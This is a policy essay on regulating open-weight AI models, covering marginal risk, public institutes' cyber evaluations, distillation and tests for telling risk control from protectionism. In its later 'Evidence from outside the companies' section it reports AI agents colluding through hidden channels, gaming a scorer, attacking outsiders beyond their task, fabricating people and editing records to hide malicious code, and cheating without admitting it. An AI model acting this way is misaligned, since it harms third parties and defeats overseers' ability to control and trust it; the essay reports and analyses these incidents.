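A law that delays every developer's releases costs a closed company some sales. If the law also required control over a model after release, it could end an open-weight developer's business, because nobody can control a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Both objections are strongest when applied to restrictions on open-weight models. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model avoids the $100 million or more that a training run near the frontier costs, and a country that does the same doesn't need a foreign company's permission to keep its services running. In July 2026, *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, combined the two objections, praising open models for ending a dependency that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

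Open-weight models also hold prices down. Any company with enough chips can host one, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared costs on tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A company that sells closed models would gain a great deal if the law removed competitors like V4-Pro.

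The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Soon afterwards, in July 2026, the Trump administration weighed action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and two dozen other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI signed within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined.

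Most incumbents therefore opposed a ban, the rule that would have protected them best, and so did Amodei. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wants his proposed mandatory tests to cover both open and closed models.

### Duties that a developer cannot perform after release

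*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can ask websites to stop sharing the file but can't revoke existing copies. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, and users can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Companies that host open models know which ones they run, so they could help with monitoring, but they can't monitor a copy on somebody's own computer.

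| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Possible | Possible |
| Publish a safety framework and risk report | Possible | Possible |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Possible until release |
| Monitor use and ban abusers | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
| Repair a safeguard that fails | Possible | Only in new copies |
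| Withdraw the model | Possible | Developer can stop sharing it but not recall copies |
| Prevent users from removing safeguards | Largely possible | Not reliably possible |

A law that relies on the first two duties treats both kinds of developer alike, but one that requires the last two bans open release without mentioning it. California's legislators saw this problem in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but its final text applied that requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

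The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence, along with basic information about the model, doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers keep for regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is normally subject to all the duties. The Commission's power to recall a model would have little effect on an open one, because the developer could take the file off its website but couldn't remove copies others had already downloaded.

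The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have no general exemption for open models. Open-weight developers hardly need one, because they can meet the laws' reporting duties. They will, however, hear about fewer incidents than companies that run their own services.

### The argument that restriction is the greater danger

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote the best-known case for openness in reply to Anderljung and colleagues' proposal for licences. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. Howard argues that a regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself away from the public and allow access only through a restricted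 service such as ChatGPT.

That creates two classes of user. Employees of a few companies have the full model, while everybody else gets a weaker version. Howard fears the rules most if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is the case they are meant for, because he argues that this difference would then become intolerable. Ambitious people will seek jobs at the companies or at the agency that licenses them, and criminals will steal the weights or bribe someone for a copy. The law would then mainly keep the full model from people who obey it. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, he thinks the rules will merely be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture.

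The two classes already exist. When American officials measured the hacking abilities of leading closed models in 2026, the companies gave them versions that the public can't buy, with some safeguards switched off. Howard's warning about concentrated power is a better argument than most complaints about regulatory moats because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives for lobbying.

His alternative is to regulate what people do with AI. Offenders would be held responsible for the harm they cause, and companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments would secure laboratory machines that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, which is a smaller job than policing the world's computers. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* illustrates this position with the example of a hammer. A society can license every buyer, or it can let anyone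 buy one and punish assault. The comparison works for tools that harm a few people at a time, but it fails for an epidemic because punishment comes too late, which is also the problem with Dickinson's reliance on courts. Securing laboratory equipment avoids that problem, and governments should do it whatever they decide about open weights.

Howard also relied on two claims that now look weaker. He said that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because models do nothing until somebody uses them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a developer's own use of a model can be dangerous. He also wrote that there was time to wait. Two years later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had gone from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to tasks that usually need ten years' experience.

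Other supporters of openness make more modest claims. In 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered more than 1,800 signatures for its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories included Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Amba Kak of AI Now, which otherwise has little in common with Ng and LeCun. The signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They disagreed about how developers should release open models, and a person could sign the statement and still support a delay before release.

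Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology later urged the American government to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models. Mozilla and Columbia University then held meetings of researchers that produced a research agenda on open models and safety, announced in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), and a framework for describing degrees of openness. The framework matters because a developer can publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret, which lets others adapt the model but makes it hard to study how it learned its biases.

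The attack on Hugging Face also shows how openness can help a defender. The company wanted AI to help it investigate, but the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its questions as an attack and blocked them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company used open-weight models instead.

### The argument that release is irreversible

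A government can lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless, but it can't recall a dangerous model once the weights are public. This asymmetry favours caution when the possible harm is very large, even if it is unlikely.

Companies that keep their models closed also have some means of catching abusers. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, notes that Anthropic screens questions to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had banned users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. If those users had been running a downloaded model, there would have been no account to ban. Closed models' safeguards also fail, so the fair comparison is between an imperfect safeguard and one that a user can remove.

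Supporters of openness answer that defenders outnumber attackers and will have the same models. Amodei doubts that this gives defenders the advantage in biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when governments hurry. Defenders are better placed in software because a company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, though many small organisations take far longer. Whether a model helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends on the threat, and may differ between hacking and disease.

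### Marginal risk

A model that explains how a disease spreads has added nothing if Wikipedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how serious the threat is without open models.
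3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete because they hadn't shown an added risk, though the studies weren't necessarily wrong. They then used the method to assess two threats themselves. They judged that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low in early 2024, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open models small enough to run on a phone had made these images much easier to produce, and the images had already harmed many victims.

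The test is fair to both sides because it can show that a model is dangerous or that it is harmless. It also has limits, some of which its creators list. It doesn't weigh added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. Mozilla has criticised arguments for restriction that rest on these "unknown unknowns", with some reason, since such arguments could justify banning anything. But unknown dangers deserve some weight in a decision to release a model, because the release can't be reversed.

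Another problem is that the baseline changes with each release. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10 per cent more likely than the last one. No release looks alarming compared with the one before, yet after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely. A regulator should therefore also compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

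Whether a restriction is useful also depends on the choice of baseline. If anyone can download Kimi K3, an American open model of equal ability adds almost no risk, so forbidding it would hurt the American developer with almost no safety benefit.

### What public institutes have measured

Britain's AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested open models against closed ones. They measure the gap as a lag, the time since the release of the closed model that the open one matches. In December 2025 AISI used outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar figure for the following spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was probably the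 most capable open-weight model at its release.

| Open model | Ability | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open models, January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". This is partly why the British results matter. The two institutes used different sets of tests on GLM-5.2 and got similar results for hacking.

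GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tests involving offensive work that was not presented as openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result can't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

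Kimi K3, released a month later, was stronger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models managed about half the time. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so these results are evidence of a threat to small, badly protected organisations but little evidence about the risk to a well-defended bank.

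AISI treats the lag of four to seven months between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open equivalent. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. If the lag held, open models would match it between August and November, though the institute warned that its results don't predict this.

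Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. It then released them. In late September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic knows a good deal about the subject but also sells a competing product, so a public institute should check the claim.

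### Distillation and the double standard

To distil a leading model, a developer might ask it millions of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale. TechRadar reports that Moonshot denied the accusation, and that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions.

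Critics see a double standard, since the leading companies trained their own models on text that they had mostly copied without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Hindustan Times points out that OpenAI signed the letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of OpenAI's terms.

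The companies have a legal answer and a strategic one. The legal answer is that training on lawfully obtained text is fair use under American copyright law because the model turns the text into something new. A distiller, they say, breaks a contract, often hides its identity, and makes a direct substitute for the product it copied. This distinction has some force, since two chatbots compete for the same customers and a novel and a chatbot seldom do. But it would persuade an illustrator or a journalist less, because AI can compete directly with their work too, and they had no chance to set terms for the companies that copied it.

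Amodei answers on strategic grounds that distillation lets China partly evade the chip controls, because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. He believes it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but writes that it can't make their models equal or superior. His main fear, however, is that an authoritarian government will have more powerful models than the United States, and by his own account distillation can't produce that result. Stopping it would therefore mostly preserve an American lead. He may think a smaller gap makes it easier for China to overtake the United States by other means, but the ladder argument applies well to a rule meant to preserve a lead.

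The two sides disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Nvidia's letter acknowledges that unlawful copying needs a response and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei says he agrees. Action against fake accounts and broken contracts would hold companies to promises they had made. A ban on distillation itself would hurt many start-ups and universities, because the technique is also an ordinary way to make a small, cheap model.

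### How openness can serve large companies

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that large companies can use "open" AI to entrench their dominance. A company that gives away a model can set the standards that others build on, and can benefit from outside programmers' unpaid work. People who download the model still need chips and data centres, which a few companies control. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware.

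The signatures on the 2026 letter fit this account. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales. Meta's open Llama models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its own advertising business. Latecomers also depend on what the publisher decides to release next. According to Brookings, the French company Mistral, which had championed openness, followed OpenAI in retreating from it in 2024. An African developer who had built on Mistral's earlier models could keep using them but had no right to the later ones.

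This objection weakens the claim that openness alone will spread power. It doesn't support restricting open models, because restrictions would leave the same companies owning the chips and reduce competition among models. It is a better argument for public computing clusters, which the signatories also requested, and for doubting a chip seller's assurance that openness is safe.

### Restrictions that the evidence could support

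Restricting an open model protects people only if the model can do something dangerous that models people have already downloaded cannot. Developers should therefore not need permission to release models that are no more capable than existing open ones. By August 2026, that included every model up to the capability of Kimi K3. Large developers releasing models at this level could reasonably be required to publish a safety framework and test results.

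The evidence supports mandatory testing and a temporary delay before releasing the weights of a model that is clearly better at hacking than any open one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners examined the model during Z.ai's voluntary two-week delay, and that OpenAI and Anthropic instead make organisations register permanently to use their most capable hacking models. A delay should last long enough for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds, which will often take more than two weeks. During the delay, a start-up could still sell access to the model through its own service. Governments should help decide who gets early access, because a company choosing for itself may overlook organisations such as a hospital in Nairobi.

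Withholding weights indefinitely requires stronger evidence. It could be right for a model that gave an ordinary person substantial help with a biological weapon, since vaccines take years, or for one that could reliably break into well-defended networks. The public tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't show that either had reached this level. The biology tests can't settle whether they had, because they measured refusals. A useful test would measure what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. A developer could then pass by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on training methods that might make this possible.

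At this level the law couldn't safely exempt small companies from testing, though the government could pay for their tests. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, about a fifth of the threshold for the heavier duties in the American state laws, yet its models were among the most capable open models in the world.

The tests would also have to measure the relevant risks. Just Security proposes one standard for all models, open or closed, American or foreign, which is a good principle. But the proposed measures include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and a model's views on Taiwan don't affect whether it can help someone make a virus.

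American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only if they act at the right points, since developers lose control once the weights are public. If the most dangerous open model were Chinese, a rule that bound only Americans would drive customers away from American start-ups, and criminals could still download the model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Webster (2026) finds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability".

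## How to tell risk control from protectionism

If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, people would die in countries that had no say in its release, whether the model was Chinese and open-weight or American and closed. This risk matters to both objections because each denies that the rule has a good enough reason. Ladder critics say leaders' only reason is to stay ahead. Moat critics say the safety benefit is too small, or that a gentler rule would provide it.

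### What a tariff moves and what a catastrophe destroys

Suppose a government puts a $2 tariff on imported shirts, which used to cost $20, and domestic factories raise their price to $22. A customer who buys a domestic shirt is $2 poorer, and the factory is up to $2 richer. If she buys an imported one, the treasury gets the $2. The tariff causes some waste, because a few people go without shirts and some factories spend $21 making shirts that foreigners would have sold for $20. But most of what customers lose goes to others in the same country, and the government can repeal the tariff next year.

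An AI-aided epidemic would destroy far more than it transferred, and no later government could repeal it. It would also cross borders, which creates a problem that good national regulation can't solve. Suppose that releasing a model would bring its home country $60 billion in benefits, with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $100 billion. If a quarter of it would fall on the home country, that country expects to come out $35 billion ahead, while everyone else expects to lose $75 billion. Even a government that cared about all its citizens, and nothing for any company's profits, might allow the release. (Foreign customers would get some benefit from the model too, which would narrow the gap.)

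A latecomer country may therefore have a better case for complaining that the leaders regulate themselves too lightly than for making the ladder argument. The same reasoning applies to latecomers' own models.

Not every reason given in the name of safety is of this kind. Courts can deal with a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. A chip ban meant to keep the United States ahead of China resembles a tariff, because it gives one country power at the other's expense.

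An incumbent's gain from a rule is also mostly a transfer. If customers pay OpenAI an extra $5 billion because a safety rule has weakened its competitors, they have a fair complaint, but the extra payments don't make the epidemic any less likely or deadly. A company's opposition to a rule also doesn't show that the rule would work.

Large companies' gain from regulation can still affect which rule a government chooses. Suppose that two rules would each cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm by 1 percentage point, a benefit worth $100 billion. The first costs society $20 billion. The second costs $50 billion and drives out small competitors, leaving the largest companies $10 billion richer. Those companies' lobbyists can truthfully say that the second rule is worth twice what it costs, although society would be $30 billion better off with the cheaper one. An alliance of bootleggers and Baptists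 can therefore do harm even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

### A break-even calculation

A rule pays for itself if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the cut in the harm's probability. The smallest worthwhile cut is therefore

cost of the rule ÷ size of the harm

For a rule that costs $50 billion and a harm of $10 trillion, the break-even reduction in probability is 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 3 per cent to 2.4 would be worth the money, but cutting it only to 2.6 would not. The $10 trillion is only an illustration, but the International Monetary Fund expected the Covid pandemic to cost the world more than that in lost output.

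People who disagree about AI rules often calculate the benefits the same way but use different probabilities. No rule removes all of a risk, so a rule's benefit depends on how likely the catastrophe would be without it and what share of that risk it removes. The table gives the expected benefit of a rule against a $10 trillion harm.

| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Rule removes a tenth of the risk | Rule removes half of the risk |
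|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1bn | $5bn |
| 1% | $10bn | $50bn |
| 5% | $50bn | $250bn |
| 20% | $200bn | $1,000bn |

A rule that costs $50 billion returns 2 cents on the dollar in the top left corner of the table and $20 on the dollar in the bottom right. Informed people hold views across that whole range, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the right row. The calculation shows what someone has to believe to support an expensive rule, but it can't settle whether the rule is worthwhile.

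This calculation is more helpful for cheap rules. A testing programme that costs $500 million needs to cut the probability of catastrophe by only 0.005 percentage points to be worthwhile. A sceptic who puts that probability at one in a thousand should still support the programme if it would remove a twentieth of the risk. A slowdown that delays benefits worth $500 billion would have to cut the probability by 5 percentage points, so anyone who thinks the total chance is below 5 per cent should reject it, however well it works.

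The calculation is easy to abuse. Costs and probabilities must cover the same period, since a rule that costs $50 billion a year for ten years costs $500 billion. A rule can also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. And if someone replaces $10 trillion with the value of humanity's future, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any rule. It is reasonable to ask advocates for evidence that the danger exists and an account of how the rule would reduce it.

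### Evidence from outside the companies

The best-documented example of the danger is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through one specified flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag.

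OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete through the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had learned to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

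The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed its seven questions in advance and could remove confidential information from the report. METR states that OpenAI made no removals important to its conclusions except those disclosed in the report. The questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to rely on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research acknowledges in its copy of the report that the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

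These serious limits weaken the explanation of the attack more than the evidence that it happened. Hugging Face itself investigated the break-in and had no reason to invent it.

A second case comes from a public body with no AI model to sell. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

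Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong in this way, but that rate is not a good guide to what would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The report is credible partly because it embarrasses AISI. The attacks came from AISI's own laboratory, which had no monitoring designed to catch them as they happened. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had improved its security.

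Sceptics can reply that the testers created the conditions for bad behaviour. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into as specified. AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI accepts much of this, but adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The conditions weren't unusual either, since people outside laboratories also give agents badly specified tasks and internet access.

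Another sceptical reply is that the agents had no hostile purpose. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted by means the wisher never wanted. The label fits, but a stranger whose computer is broken into is harmed whether or not the agent was hostile, so the break-in is still an externality.

In December, AISI reported on how good models had become at hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to build. The two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber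 range* (2026).

The simulation had automated protection but no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The Centre also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Those attacks were real, but "AI-assisted" can mean anything from writing a convincing email to planning the whole break-in.

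The strongest sceptical reply is that none of this evidence gives a probability for the table. It shows that agents sometimes attack outsiders without instructions and that their skill is growing quickly. It doesn't show that they could do $10 trillion of damage, and it has no bearing on biological weapons. It is good evidence for spending $500 million on tests, but much weaker evidence for a slowdown that costs a thousand times as much.

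Independent testing matters because companies and outsiders can reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that in its own simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be honest, since they come from different tests, but a regulator who had seen only the company's would have been badly misled. Asking the model doesn't help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks and most wouldn't admit it.

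Outsiders still depend on the companies for access. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to keep new models from AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI evidently hadn't ended all cooperation, because the December test used its models with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR couldn't run the main model. American air-crash investigators have a legal right to the wreckage, and AI investigators will need a similar right in case a company one day prefers to keep them out.

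### Tests from trade law

Trade lawyers have spent decades trying to separate real health rules from disguised tariffs. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government break the treaty's ordinary rules for certain purposes, including protecting human life and health and conserving natural resources. But even a measure with a legitimate purpose doesn't qualify if the government applies it in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions, or "a disguised restriction on international trade".

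The United States failed the fairness test in *US–Gasoline*, a case Venezuela and Brazil brought to the World Trade Organization. An American rule meant to stop petrol from getting dirtier used 1990 petrol as the baseline. Most domestic refiners could use the quality of their own 1990 petrol, but imported petrol generally had to match a national average. An American refinery whose petrol was dirtier than average in 1990 could therefore keep selling it, while a Venezuelan refinery had to clean up identical petrol.

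In 1996 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that clean air was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the United States because of how it had treated foreign refiners. American officials had said that foreign refiners' records would be hard to check, but they hadn't seriously tried to arrange checks with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments. They had also considered the cost to domestic refiners but not to foreign ones. The United States then kept the clean-air rule but let foreign refiners apply to use their own 1990 figures.

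Even a complete ban can be risk control rather than protectionism. France banned asbestos from 1997, and Canada, a large exporter, complained that people could handle its variety safely if they followed strict procedures. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body upheld the ban. France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease, and "controlled use" would have left builders and home owners exposed. A less strict rule counts as an alternative only if it achieves the protection the government has legitimately chosen. The ban also helped companies that made substitutes for asbestos, but the health risk was the same either way.

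The judges also held that France didn't have to quantify the risk. That is useful for AI regulation, where any number would be a guess. But the ruling doesn't let regulators act without evidence, because in this case doctors had already seen asbestos kill people for decades.

*US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012) concerned an American ban on cigarettes with flavours such as clove, which was meant to discourage young people from smoking but exempted menthol. Almost all the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and almost all the menthol ones were American. Menthol had about a quarter of the American market, while clove had about 0.1 per cent. The United States argued that banning menthol might overwhelm clinics with people in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body was unconvinced, since menthol smokers are addicted to nicotine and could still buy ordinary cigarettes.

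The judges in this case applied the WTO's agreement on technical regulations, which has its own test for discrimination, rather than Article XX. They accepted keeping clove cigarettes from teenagers, but objected that the menthol exemption didn't fit the ban's purpose because menthol also makes smoking easier to start. Indonesia won little in practice, as the United States kept both the ban and the exemption. The two governments settled in 2014.

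WTO law wouldn't resolve most disputes about AI. It protects foreign trade, so it doesn't help a Californian start-up that a Californian incumbent has shut out. Governments can also invoke a separate exception for national security, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. But legislators can borrow the reasoning of WTO law and ask, for example, whether a foreign developer that meets the same safety standard gets the same treatment.

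Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies has features of both risk control and protectionism. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. He would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards. If those standards concerned security against theft and testing for dangerous abilities, any country could in principle join by meeting them. The plan would look more like protectionism if a country could meet every standard and still be excluded because it competed too well.

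### DuPont and the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a better guide to motive than any of the trade cases, because a powerful incumbent supported the rule and stood to gain from it. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, had resisted regulation for years before it backed international limits in 1986. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

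CFCs were cheap chemicals that many companies could make. Their replacements were harder to produce and sold for more, and DuPont was well placed to develop them. DuPont also preferred a treaty to an American law, because a law that applied only in the United States would have left the market to European producers. A critic who accused DuPont of building a moat in 1988 would have been at least partly right. But the ban was still justified, because scientists outside the company had proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, and a British team had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

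DuPont's interests may have affected what replaced CFCs. Some of the main substitutes, called HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. HFCs were still a great improvement on CFCs, and it would be unfair to blame DuPont alone for their use. But good reasons for banning a product don't justify every replacement that the ban's supporters want to sell.

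The Montreal Protocol also addressed the ladder argument. Rich countries had produced most of the CFCs, and poorer countries wanted refrigerators too. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to create a fund to help pay for the change, and China and India joined only after that. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects. Members also pressed countries to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that stayed out.

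A grace period made sense for CFCs because ozone damage depended on the total amount released worldwide, so a poor country could add a little without causing a disaster. A single AI model, however, might do enormous harm on its own. A ten-year exemption from testing models for biological-weapons risks would therefore be dangerous for everyone, including the country that received it. Latecomers would do better to ask for money and access to safe models. Over more than three decades, the CFC fund has spent only about half of 1 per cent of what the largest American technology companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

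### Five questions for an AI rule

These cases and the break-even calculation suggest five questions:

1. Does the rule bind the leader?
2. Is it proportionate to the danger?
3. Is there a less exclusionary means of getting the same protection?
4. Is the evidence independent of those who gain?
5. Does the rule compensate latecomers?

A rule can formally apply to the leader but spare it in practice, as the American petrol rule did for domestic refiners, so the test is whether the leader would have to change what it does. Whether the rule is proportionate depends on the break-even calculation, which should be done with both the sceptic's and the advocate's probabilities.

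A less exclusionary alternative is a fair comparison only if it works as well as the original rule. It doesn't have to weaken the safety requirements. Vipra and Korinek recommend that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and also use competition law to keep the market open. They suggest that the leading developers may need to be regulated like public utilities, with rules on prices and equal access. A legislator who worries about a moat could keep a strict safety test and stop the companies that pass it from exploiting their position.

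Independence from AI companies matters more for measurements than for arguments. Anderljung and colleagues' case for regulation had co-authors employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but anyone can read it and look for mistakes. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its tests of an unreleased model without the company's permission.

The five answers don't carry equal weight, so they shouldn't simply be added up into a score. A rule that costs far more than the harm it prevents should be dropped, even if it treats everyone fairly. If a rule's only failure is that poor countries get no compensation, the remedy is to compensate them.

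| | Uniform slowdown | Pre-release approval | Rule exempting existing leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds the leader? | Yes | Yes, if everyone takes the same test | No |
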